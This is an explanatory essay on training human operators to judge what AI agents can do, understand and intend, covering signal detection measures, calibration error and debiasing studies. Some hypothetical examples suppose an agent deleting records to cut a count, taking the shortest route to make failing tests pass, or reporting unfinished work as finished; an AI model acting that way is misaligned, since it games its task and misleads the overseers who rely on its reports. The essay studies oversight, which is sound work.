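# Can operators be trained to judge accurately what AI agents understand and intend?

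## What operators attribute to AI agents and how errors are scored

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Most agents still work under some human supervision. A person, called the operator, sets the task, reviews the output, and accepts it, corrects it or stops the run. The operator needs a fairly accurate picture of what the agent can do, whether it has understood the task and what it is trying to achieve. People sometimes overestimate an agent's abilities and accept bad work, or underestimate them and reject good work.

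Engineers and psychologists first studied these errors in cockpits, on ships' bridges and in control rooms, before language models existed. Whether training can correct the errors depends more than one might expect on how researchers count them. An operator who rejects more bad work after a course may have learned to recognise it, or may just be rejecting more of everything.

### The operator and three separate judgments

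"Operator" here means a human supervisor, the sense in which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) wrote of "human operators" who switch automation on and off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses "oversight personnel" for the same role. Some AI developers use "operator" to mean a business that builds a product on their model. Such a business is a deployer, and it may employ operators in the older sense.

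Suppose a firm asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records, and the agent deletes forty, several of which belonged to different people with the same name. An operator reading the log can form beliefs about the agent's competence, understanding and intent. Competence is how often the agent succeeds at this kind of work. Understanding is whether it grasped that a duplicate is one customer entered twice, and that a shared name is not enough. Intent is whether it meant to delete records that weren't duplicates, perhaps to bring the record count down, or deleted them by accident.

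One of these beliefs can be true while another is false. An agent with an excellent record may misread this particular instruction, and an agent that read it correctly may be pursuing a different goal. The deleted records are about equally consistent with a well-intentioned agent that misunderstood the task and one that understood it but had a bad aim.

A belief about what an agent understands can be tested because it implies predictions about new cases. An operator who thinks the agent has the right idea of a duplicate should expect it to keep both records for two Maria Lopezes at different addresses, and to merge the records for Bob Chan and Robert Chan at the same address. Running the agent on those records tests the prediction. If it deletes one of the Lopez records, the operator over-attributed understanding. An operator who expected a failure under-attributed it if the agent handles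 both pairs correctly. This scoring doesn't depend on whether a machine truly understands anything or is conscious, so two operators who disagree about that earn the same score if they make the same predictions.

### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) worked out a version of this approach for chess computers. He described three ways to predict what such a machine will do. In the *physical stance*, one reasons from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is hopeless in practice for a whole game of chess, but it is the right stance for a breakdown, such as when one predicts that an unplugged machine will do nothing. In the *design stance*, one reasons from what the parts are for and assumes that they work. In the *intentional stance*, one ascribes information and goals to the machine and asks what it would be most rational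 to do, given both.

According to Dennett, the best chess programs had become so complex by 1971 that even their designers could not predict their moves from the design. An opponent could predict better by finding the best move and expecting the machine to play it. Dennett thought doubts about whether the computer "really" had beliefs were misplaced, because he claimed only that ascribing beliefs to it helps to predict and explain its behavior. The calculation is the same whether we call them beliefs or stored information.

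An operator can use all three stances in one session. Explaining that the agent stopped because the network connection dropped uses the physical stance. Predicting that it will probably lose the instruction from the start of the run, because it can hold only so much text at once, uses the design stance. Predicting that it will look for the shortest way to make the failing tests pass, because it was told to make them pass, uses the intentional stance.

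The intentional stance is the most convenient of the three for a complicated agent, and the easiest to get wrong. It assumes that the system is well designed for its goals, so a design flaw can falsify a prediction without warning. Dennett also noticed that when such a prediction fails, people first revise the information they had ascribed ("he must not have heard") or the goals, and only later question the rationality of the whole system. This charity is usually sensible between people, but with an AI agent it seems to lead easily to over-attribution, because an operator can always explain a blunder by a missing fact or a hidden aim when the agent simply lacked the ability.

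Dennett also argues that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other, which is why operators could not tell from the deleted customer records alone what the agent had understood and what it intended. He adds that an agent must do more than store information to have it in the sense that matters for prediction. Someone who owns an encyclopedia in a language they cannot read has its contents only in a weak sense. Likewise, a policy document may be in an agent's working text without affecting anything the agent does.

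### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Most later work on reliance uses terms from Parasuraman and Riley. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. They also defined *abuse*, in which designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for its effect on human performance. Lee and See (2004) set out to explain misuse and disuse in *Trust in automation*. One of their examples of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and ran aground without the crew intervening. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the possible benefit.

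Lee and See explain reliance in terms of trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour that trust influences but doesn't determine, because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect it. An operator with ten minutes left in a shift may accept an output they don't believe. Over-attribution is a mistaken belief and over-reliance is a mistaken acceptance, so they need separate measures, and a training course could change one without changing the other.

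Trust can fail to match a system's capabilities in several ways. *Calibration* is how closely the level of trust matches the level of capability. Operators overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its capability and distrust it when their trust falls short. *Resolution* is how precisely trust varies with capability. If an agent succeeds at 30% of one kind of task and 95% of another, but the operator's confidence rises only from 70% to 75%, resolution is poor. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole.

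The quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) illustrates specificity well. It put 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents into teams, which could let an agent answer on its own or mute it. One agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to have the agent muted. Under the rules, muted agents still offered suggestions in the discussion rounds, so a team could distrust an agent's judgment about when to speak and still use its knowledge.

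Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information that trust can rest on, which only partly match competence, understanding and intent. *Performance* is close to competence. *Process* concerns how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation, not what an agent has understood about a task. *Purpose* concerns what the designers intended and whether people are using the system that way. For an autopilot, the designers' intent covers most of what an operator might want to know about its aims. But an agent that picks its own intermediate steps may pursue a subgoal that no designer planned, so beliefs about its intent need a separate category.

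### Counting acceptances and rejections

Call an output sound if it does what the task required, and unsound if it doesn't. Let H be the share of sound outputs that the operator accepts, and F the share of unsound outputs that the operator accepts. Then:

over-reliance rate = F

under-reliance rate = 1 − H

Each rate has its own denominator, so neither depends on how many sound or unsound outputs the agent produced. Some published studies instead divide by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, so comparing percentages across papers without checking the denominators can be badly misleading.

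The denominators differ because researchers disagree about which cases should count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that scored only whether people ended up following right advice and not following wrong advice. This method counts people as over-relying even if they would have made the same mistake alone. Another ten experiments used a pair of measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 to avoid this problem. Participants answer first, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. *Relative AI-reliance* (RAIR) is calculated over the cases in which the person was initially wrong and the AI was right, and *relative self-reliance* (RSR) over those in which the person was initially right and the AI was wrong.

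RAIR = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases with the person wrong and the AI right

RSR = retentions of one's own right answer ÷ all cases with the person right and the AI wrong

RAIR and RSR would both equal 1 in an ideal user, but they can move in opposite directions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) found this when 46 lay participants diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants had advice from two models, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with far too many dengue cases. The researchers chose the examples so that each model was right in exactly half of them. With the balanced model, average RAIR was 0.55 and average RSR was 0.58. With the skewed model, RSR rose to 0.75 because participants resisted wrong advice more often, which would look like an improvement by itself. But RAIR fell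 to 0.12 because they had nearly stopped taking right advice.

RAIR and RSR suit advisers better than agents because they require the operator's own first answer, and someone who receives the result of two hours' autonomous work usually doesn't have one. H and F require only a verdict on whether the output was sound, though that can be hard to reach for open-ended work. Raees and Papangelis point out that reliance measures come mostly from classification tasks with fixed right answers, and that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers.

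An error rate also doesn't measure how large each error was. In the quiz tournament, teams made 73% of their decisions to mute an agent later than a perfectly informed team would have, and 18% too early. Over-reliance was therefore more common, but under-reliance produced larger errors, with the early decisions coming nearly ten questions too soon on average.

### Discrimination and criterion

Neither H nor F alone shows whether an operator can tell good work from bad. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies decisions made on uncertain evidence, combines the two to measure this ability. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

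Imagine that every output leaves the operator with an impression of how good it looks. Sound outputs look better on average, but the two groups overlap, each spread out in a bell curve. The operator sets a cut-off and accepts whatever falls above it. *Discrimination*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in units of their spread. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the usual methods of calculation, and for the case of equal spread the formulas are short:

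d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means that the operator accepts sound and unsound outputs at the same rate. The value of c is negative when the operator is lenient and positive when the operator is strict. Some oversight studies treat the fault as the signal and count a correct rejection as a hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

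An invented example shows how the two quantities can change separately. An agent produces 80 sound outputs and 20 unsound ones. At first the operator accepts 72 of the sound outputs and 8 of the unsound ones. After a warning about AI mistakes, the same operator accepts 48 sound outputs and 2 unsound ones from a comparable batch. The last column of the table instead shows an operator who has actually become better at the job.

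| | Before | Stricter | Better at telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs accepted, of 80 | 72 | 48 | 72 |
| Unsound outputs accepted, of 20 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| H | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| F (over-reliance) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 − H (under-reliance) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 | 2.56 |
| c | −0.51 | +0.51 | 0.00 |
| Wrong decisions, of 100 | 16 | 34 | 10 |

In the first column, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53, and in the second it is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53, so the warning made the operator no better at telling sound outputs from faulty ones. It only moved the cut-off, which lowered over-reliance from 40% to 10% and raised under-reliance from 10% to 40%. A study that measured only over-reliance would report a striking success, even though wrong decisions more than doubled because most of this agent's work was sound.

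Being stricter may still be worthwhile. The operator in the example rejected 6 more unsound outputs but also 24 more sound ones, which is a net benefit if accepting an unsound output does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. No criterion is best in every case. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral criterion works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and a lenient one works best when the AI is more accurate. But a manager can make operators stricter with a one-line instruction to reject anything doubtful, so training ought to achieve something that an instruction can't.

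Criterion shifts occur in real data, and ordinary accuracy scores can miss them. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone and others had simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or d′, but people who received an explicit AI recommendation had criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those working alone, depending on what accompanied the recommendation. A "hit" in that experiment meant spotting a theme that was present, so a lower criterion means that people needed less evidence to say yes. It doesn't directly measure how readily they accepted the AI's work. Participants who knew more about the task had higher d′, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on the criterion.

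In the example, F is calculated from 20 unsound outputs, and the 95% confidence interval around a d′ of 1.53 runs from roughly 0.9 to 2.2. One operator's improvement would have to be very large to show in a batch of that size, which is why experiments compare groups. If an operator accepts no unsound outputs, z(F) is infinite, so researchers usually add a small correction to the counts. The formulas also assume equal spread, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) states explicitly when it applies the same measures to language models' decisions about when to act. If sound outputs vary much more in appearance than unsound ones, or the reverse, a change of cut-off alone can look like a change in d′.

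### Expected calibration error

Accepting and rejecting are yes-or-no acts. An operator can also say how likely an output is to be sound, or how likely the agent is to succeed at a task it has not yet tried, and such estimates come closer to the beliefs that attribution is about. Calibration in this narrower, numerical sense is the match between those probabilities and the agent's actual record. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch. One sorts N outputs into groups by the probability the operator gave them. If group b has n_b outputs, an average stated probability of p_b and an actual share s_b of sound outputs, then:

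ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_b − s_b|, summed over all the groups

Suppose the operator gives 60 of the 100 outputs a 90% chance of being sound, and 51 of those (85%) are. The other 40 get a 50% chance, and 29 (72.5%) are sound. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The operator was too confident about the first group and too doubtful about the second, but the overall averages, 74% stated and 80% actual, look like mild pessimism throughout. The absolute values in the formula stop the two errors from cancelling. They also discard the direction of each error, so a study of over- and under-attribution should report the groups as well as the total. The total also depends somewhat on how one draws the groups, and small groups make it noisy.

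Good calibration does not imply good discrimination. An operator who learns that the agent is right 80% of the time, and says "80%" about every output, has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero but cannot tell which outputs are wrong. Lee and See would call this missing ability resolution. Knowing the overall rate is still useful, especially for deciding what to delegate, because people must decide that before there is any output to inspect.

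When training makes an operator more doubtful across the board, d′ stays the same whether the new doubt is a correction or an overcorrection, but calibration can distinguish the two. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and the operator used to estimate 95%. If the operator now estimates 80%, the error is gone. If the operator now estimates 60%, over-attribution has become a larger under-attribution, and ECE has risen from 0.15 to 0.20.

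### What would count as success

Training succeeds, on these measures, if discrimination rises or calibration error falls. It fails if it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To tell the difference, a study must include both sound and unsound outputs and report the results for each, which many studies don't do. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 of the 22 experiments measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance. A course tested only on faulty outputs would appear to succeed even if it just made operators suspicious of every output.

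How often people agree with an AI is a poor substitute, although it can be measured without knowing who was right. The first operator in the table accepts 80 of 100 outputs from an agent that is right 80 times out of 100. The acceptance rate matches the agent's accuracy, yet the operator makes 16 wrong decisions. An operator who accepted 80 outputs at random would agree just as often but would make about 32 wrong decisions and have a d′ of zero. People may also agree with an AI only because both have made the same mistake. In the quiz tournament, when one of a team's two AI teammates confirmed the team's wrong first answer, the team's rate of under-reliance rose to 64.5%.

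Even an "appropriate reliance" score, which takes correctness into account, can rise simply because people follow the AI more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports two comparisons in which adding explanations to an AI's advice raised this score, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. The effect of explanations on how far participants followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and participants corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). People who follow an AI somewhat more will score better whenever the AI is mostly right, so the study does not treat the gain as evidence that participants could tell right advice from wrong.

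Self-reported trust is an even less direct measure of operators' judgment than their agreement with the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own trust and reliance correlated with how often they followed the AI's recommendations at r = 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement, itself a poor guide to judgment. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which questionnaire scores ran opposite to what one would expect. In one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. If operators report less trust after a course, we therefore can't conclude that their reliance or judgment has changed.

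### Retention and transfer

An improvement on the day of training may not last or carry over outside the classroom. *Retention* is how much of an effect remains after a delay. If operators' average d′ rises from 1.5 to 2.1 on the day and is 1.8 a month later, they have retained half of the gain. A comparison group must take the same tests both times without the training, since people may improve just by repeating a task.

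*Near transfer* means the effect appears on new cases much like those used in training. For example, operators who practised judging an agent's clean-up of customer lists might be tested on its clean-up of supplier lists. *Far transfer* means the effect appears when the task, the agent or the working conditions are substantially different, such as when operators review another model's code under time pressure. The difference is one of degree, and researchers who claim either should state what changed between training and test. Retesting people on the same outputs they trained on shows neither, because they may remember the answers.

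An AI agent may change between training and test, a complication that seldom arose in classic training research. An operator can correctly remember that an agent confuses customers who share a name, but apply that lesson to a new version that no longer does so. On a delayed test, this error would look the same as forgetting unless the test included outputs from both versions.

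## The case for training: evidence from debiasing research

Psychologists have spent about fifty years trying to train people out of *biases*, which are tendencies to make errors of judgment in a predictable direction. One example is looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes. Debiasing training is instruction or practice meant to reduce a bias. In the main experiments, participants judged other people, statistics, business decisions and world events, not AI. But crediting an AI agent with too much or too little understanding or intent can also be a systematic error. Some researchers also tested participants months after training, or without telling them they were being tested.

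According to *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), early debiasing training usually helped only within a narrow speciality. Weather forecasters give well-calibrated chances of rain but are overconfident about general knowledge. Physicians, like untrained patients, change their preferences between treatments when they see the same results as survival rates instead of death rates. Many researchers therefore gave up on training and tried changing incentives or the presentation of choices. The modern case for training rests on methods that add practice and personal feedback to lectures.

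### How the methods work

The simplest method is to warn people that a bias exists and tell them which way it skews their judgment. Warnings do little by themselves. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, point out that people must also know what to do about a bias and notice when it applies. Noticing is hard partly because of the *bias blind spot*, the tendency to think oneself less biased than one's peers. An operator who has learned that people trust fluent reports too much can agree and still not suspect that they are making the same mistake with the report they are reading.

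People using the "consider the opposite" technique ask how they would know if a judgment were wrong before they settle on it. An operator about to accept an agent's clean-up of customer records would ask what the file would look like if the agent had misunderstood what a duplicate is, then check the file for those signs. This brings up evidence that people tend to neglect when checking an idea they favour. Aczel and colleagues cite studies in which the technique reduced overconfidence and *anchoring*, the pull of the first number one hears. They also cite evidence that listing too many counter-arguments can itself bias the decision.

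*Analogical training* is meant to help people notice when a principle they have learned applies. People who learn a principle through one story often miss it in another because they pay more attention to the details than to the structure. The trainer presents cases that look different, and the learner has to find what they have in common. In one negotiation study, management students who compared cases were nearly three times as likely to apply the principle in actual bargaining as students who read them without comparing them.

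Aczel and colleagues tested this analogical method on ten biases at once, with 154 Hungarian university students. In three-hour sessions, trainees saw which test questions they had got wrong, worked out the principle behind several examples and recalled making the same mistake in their own lives. They then learned a strategy against it and predicted when they would next need it. Other students received only awareness training or no training. Four weeks later, the analogical group had improved on problems about statistical principles, such as the unreliability of small samples, but not on the other biases, which included overconfidence.

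The most elaborate method is a computer game that provokes biased decisions so that players can learn from them. In *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a missing neighbour, deciding what evidence to look for and how to interpret other characters' behaviour. At the end of each level, experts explain the biases and how to counter them. The player then sees how biased their own decisions were and does practice problems with immediate feedback.

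Some of the game's lessons would be useful to an operator. Players learn to test a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by looking for P without Q, which would refute it, instead of collecting more cases of P with Q. An operator who believes "if the agent reports a job as finished, it is finished" should therefore search the reported completions for unfinished work. In another problem, a cake turned out well with honey, margarine and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients. To find out whether the honey was responsible, a player should replace only the honey. An operator can likewise change an agent's instructions one line at a time to find the line that caused a failure.

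### What an hour of training achieved

Morewedge and colleagues ran two experiments with paid volunteers in Pittsburgh. They randomly assigned each person to play a game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video on the same three biases. The first experiment, with 243 people, used the Terry Hughes game. The second, with 238, used a sequel about anchoring, *representativeness* (judging how probable something is by how typical it looks) and *social projection* (assuming that others think and feel as one does). Everyone took a bias test before the training and another right after it. About 81% took a third test online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and twelve in the second.

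The table gives the reductions in bias as Cohen's *d*, which is the change divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen's *d* is different from d′, which measures discrimination.

| Bias | Game, at once | Game, after the delay | Video, at once | Video, after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot (8 weeks) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
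| Confirmation bias (8 weeks) | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error (8 weeks) | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Anchoring (12 weeks) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Social projection (12 weeks) | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness (12 weeks) | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

These are large effects for an hour of training. In the first experiment, the game players' overall bias score fell by 46% and was still 35% below its starting point eight weeks later. The videos reduced bias by 19% at first and 20% after eight weeks. In the second experiment, the game reduced bias by 32% at first and 24% after twelve weeks, while the videos reduced it by 26% and then 19%.

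Knowing about biases proved to be a separate skill from avoiding them. Right after training in the first experiment, video viewers scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising the three biases and telling them apart, and game players scored 59, but the players' own judgments were less biased. A firm that compared two courses by testing operators on the definition of automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking) might therefore choose the less effective one.

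People also improved on forms of confirmation bias that the game did not teach. The test covered six forms, and the game taught three of them. Immediately after playing, people had improved by almost the same amount on the taught forms (0.78) and the untaught ones (0.79). Eight weeks later, the effect was 0.24 on the taught forms and 0.65 on the untaught ones. It would be odd for training to have a more lasting effect on material it did not cover, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for starting scores.

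Participants may have improved because they practiced the test itself. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so the figures in the table include any gain from this practice. Several of the researchers had also helped make the games, though an independent party checked their analysis.

### The fundamental attribution error and AI agents

Of the six biases, the *fundamental attribution error* is closest to the mistake operators make. It is the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and neglect their situation. For example, someone might think a colleague who answers curtly is rude, when in fact she is about to miss a train.

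An operator reading an agent's log has a similar problem. Any action reflects both fairly lasting properties of the agent, such as its competence and aims, and the situation it was in, including the wording of the instruction, the files and tools available, and the error messages it received. The agent that deleted forty customer records may have a poor idea of what a duplicate is, or the address column may have failed to load, leaving it only names to compare. Whether an operator expects the same mistake in the next file will depend on whether they blame the agent or the missing column.

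Operators who neglect the situation can credit an agent with too little understanding or too much. They might blame incompetence when the agent failed because a column was missing, or credit understanding when it succeeded because someone had left a list of the duplicates in the folder. The remedy in the game and the video is to consider how the situation might have influenced behavior before judging character, and it would apply to both cases. Operators even have an advantage over people who judge other people, because they can often restore the missing column and run the agent again.

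Morewedge and colleagues tested only explanations of human behaviour, so applying their results to agents is an inference. Most adults know what it is like to be late or tired, but an operator may not know which features of a situation affect an agent's behaviour. An operator trained to look for situational causes may also overcorrect and dismiss a lasting fault as a glitch. The researchers' scale runs from no biased answers to all biased answers, so a trainee who blamed the situation for everything would presumably get a perfect score. A course for operators would therefore need test cases in which the agent was at fault.

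Still, the attribution error has responded to training more consistently than most biases. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reviews ten experiments that addressed it, several of which used games by other teams. In the studies by Clegg, Shaw, Veinott and their colleagues, games reduced the error immediately and eight weeks later. In one experiment by Dunbar and colleagues, playing a second time further reduced confirmation bias but not the attribution error.

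### A business decision outside the laboratory

A bias questionnaire that follows a lesson on bias reminds people of what they have just learned. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubted that training would help without such reminders, which most operators lack on an ordinary working day. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether it would with graduate business students at HEC Paris. The school offered the students the Terry Hughes game as free training in managerial decisions. The students also had to solve a business case in one of their regular courses, and the syllabus did not announce it. Different staff ran the game and the case, and nobody mentioned a connection between them. Because students had signed up for game sessions on different dates, 182 of the 290 in the analysis had played before they got the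 case and 108 had not.

The case puts the student in charge of a motor-racing team that must either race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. The story and the payoffs favour racing. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and on its own it has no clear pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the races without failures. The student must compare the two to see that failure is nearly certain in that day's cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

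Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained students. If the training caused this gap of 13.4 percentage points, it kept about one trained student in seven or eight from making the mistake. The error was 19% less common among trained students, which is the figure in the journal's current abstract for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. The article originally gave 29%, which does not match its own percentages. The effect did not fade significantly over time. Of the students who had played within the previous 11 days, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played six or seven weeks earlier.

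The students were not randomly assigned to their dates, so better decision makers might have signed up earlier. Sellier and colleagues report that grades and admission-test scores did not account for the effect. The effect was also at least as large among the 94 students who played within three days of the case, before or after. In that group, 48.0% of the trained students and 72.7% of the untrained students chose to race. The trained students also scored lower on a scale of the fundamental attribution error (*d* = 0.63). This is better evidence than the before-and-after figures from Pittsburgh because it compares trained people with untrained ones.

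It is less clear that the students had become better at telling when to race and when to withdraw. Withdrawing was both the right answer and the cautious one, and there was no companion case in which racing was right. Sellier and colleagues considered whether the game had just made people more conservative. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but the effect of training remained significant when the analysis controlled for confidence. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a person can be cautious and confident at the same time.

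The students' written reasons also leave the question open. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07 for untrained students), but not significantly more against it. They mentioned temperature, the decisive factor, no more than the untrained students did. Training seems to have made students less likely to talk themselves into racing, which is useful but different from helping them find the evidence that should have stopped them.

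### Training people to estimate probabilities

Forecasting is the closest parallel to calibration training for operators. A forecaster who gives a treaty a 70% chance of being signed by June makes the same kind of estimate as an operator who gives an agent a 70% chance of finishing a task correctly, and both kinds of estimate can be checked against outcomes.

The best-known experiment comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university-based team that competed in four forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Each year its volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The team randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or to training that took no more than an hour. The training taught people to start from *base rates*, meaning how often similar events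 have happened, to revise their estimates in proportion to new evidence, to average independent estimates and to watch for common biases.

The team measured accuracy with the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question with forecast probability p, and an outcome o that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the version used in the tournament is:

Brier score = 2 × (p − o)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecast of 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. The score rewards both calibration and resolution, which here means telling an agent's right outputs from its wrong ones. An operator who says "80%" about every output of an agent that is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated but averages 0.32, and can improve on that only through better resolution.

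Trained forecasters beat the control group in all four years, by 10 to 12% in the first two and 6 to 7% in the last two. Their lead lasted from the start of each nine-month season to the end. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that the probability training improved both calibration and resolution in the early tournaments. This is the clearest evidence in the debiasing literature that a short course can do more than make people warier.

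The training also included comparing a case with similar past events, a skill operators could use directly. Among trained forecasters, forecasts explained by such comparisons tended to be more accurate. Before reading an agent's confident summary of a new task, an operator would check how many of its last fifty tasks of that kind it completed properly. The link is a correlation, however, and it relies on forecasters' own reports of which principles they used.

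Operators may gain somewhat less from training than these forecasters did. The forecasters were keen volunteers, and in the later years about two-thirds of them had some graduate education. The analysis also excluded anyone who had attempted 30 questions or fewer. Part of the trained group's advantage in the first year came from updating their forecasts more often. Experience in an earlier tournament alone brought no significant improvement, even though forecasters could see their scores. Other experiments have tested whether operators learn more from seeing an AI's errors.

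### How long the effects last and how far they carry

Korteling and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, looked for studies that had tested debiasing after at least two weeks or in a realistic setting unlike the training. They screened 52 articles and kept 12, which described 17 experiments. All 12 measured retention, but only the study by Sellier and colleagues measured transfer to real behaviour as Korteling's team defined it. Their definition required a different kind of problem from the one used in training and participants who did not know what the researchers were testing.

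Most of the evidence on retention was favourable. Eleven of the 12 articles dealt with games or videos, and most found that the games still reduced bias after a delay, usually of eight weeks and never more than 12. Games generally did better than videos, but Lee and colleagues found that a game was no more effective than a slide lecture, and that only people given both kept their gains after four weeks. Rhodes and colleagues also tested people after an unrelated video and found that bias fell somewhat even without training, though it fell more with the games. This supports the suspicion that repeated testing accounts for part of the Pittsburgh results.

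Korteling and colleagues nevertheless concluded that there was insufficient evidence that debiasing would substantially improve real-life decisions. Nearly all the studies covered the same six biases, which the US intelligence community had chosen, and none lasted a year. The reviewers suspect that trainees learn a "trick", such as looking for disconfirming evidence when they see a hypothesis, without changing how they think. They expect this because they attribute biases to the way networks of nerve cells process information and to habits of thought that served our ancestors, and an hour's course is unlikely to change either.

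The review is right about how little evidence there was on transfer, but some of its reasoning is too harsh. The 12 articles should be counted out of 23, not 52, because the other 29 were not proper tests of debiasing, and some were not even experiments. Counting them out of 52 makes the field seem to check its results less often than it does. The review also misreads the Paris result. It says that transfer occurred in about 19% of the students and calls this too few to be substantial, but 19% is the relative fall in the rate of a mistake. Nobody can tell which individual students the training affected.

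Defenders of training can also accept the charge that it teaches tricks. An operator who reliably looks for the case that would prove the agent wrong will catch more errors, even if the rest of their thinking doesn't improve. Far transfer also matters less for a firm that can train operators on the work they will supervise. The weather forecasters' skill was useful for forecasting even though it did not extend to general knowledge. Operators must still be able to apply what they learned when the task or model changes.

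Sellier and colleagues addressed an older worry that training might spoil mental shortcuts that usually serve people well. Their trained students chose the better option more often, so training helped in that case. Writing for PsyPost, they acknowledged that the finding came from a single field experiment and needed repeating in other domains. The experiment also can't rule out harm when the bold choice is correct.

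### Newer and larger trials

The evidence has grown since the review, and the average effect now looks smaller than the games suggested. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. It pooled 41 of them and reported an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained students. *Change my mind* (2025), the University of Queensland's press statement on the study, said that training can reverse erroneous thinking, which is a generous description of an effect that size.

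Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and Swaryandini and colleagues could not say whether the gains would matter outside the classroom. They also found that representativeness was hard to overcome, although the Pittsburgh training had its largest effects on that bias. Results seem to depend heavily on the course and the test. The pooled figure is still probably the better guide to what an ordinary course would achieve because, unlike the Pittsburgh figures, it compares trained people with controls.

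Some individual programmes have done much better than the average. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (Martínez, Matute and colleagues, 2024) tested a programme that taught high-school students to resist *causal illusions*, which means seeing cause and effect where there is none. For example, an operator might believe that adding "think carefully" to a prompt fixed an agent that would have succeeded anyway. The programme reached 1,668 students in 40 schools and had medium to large effects. Among the 353 students followed up six months later, the benefit had lasted.

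Professionals can benefit as well as students. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave a 40-minute session to more than half of the experts who assess national risks for one European government, and to master's students in related subjects. The session combined a scripted explanation with the same racing case, this time as a group exercise. The analysts started with less confirmation bias than the students, and the training reduced it about equally in both groups. After the training, the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. The experiment had no untrained group, so practice with the test may again explain part of the gain.

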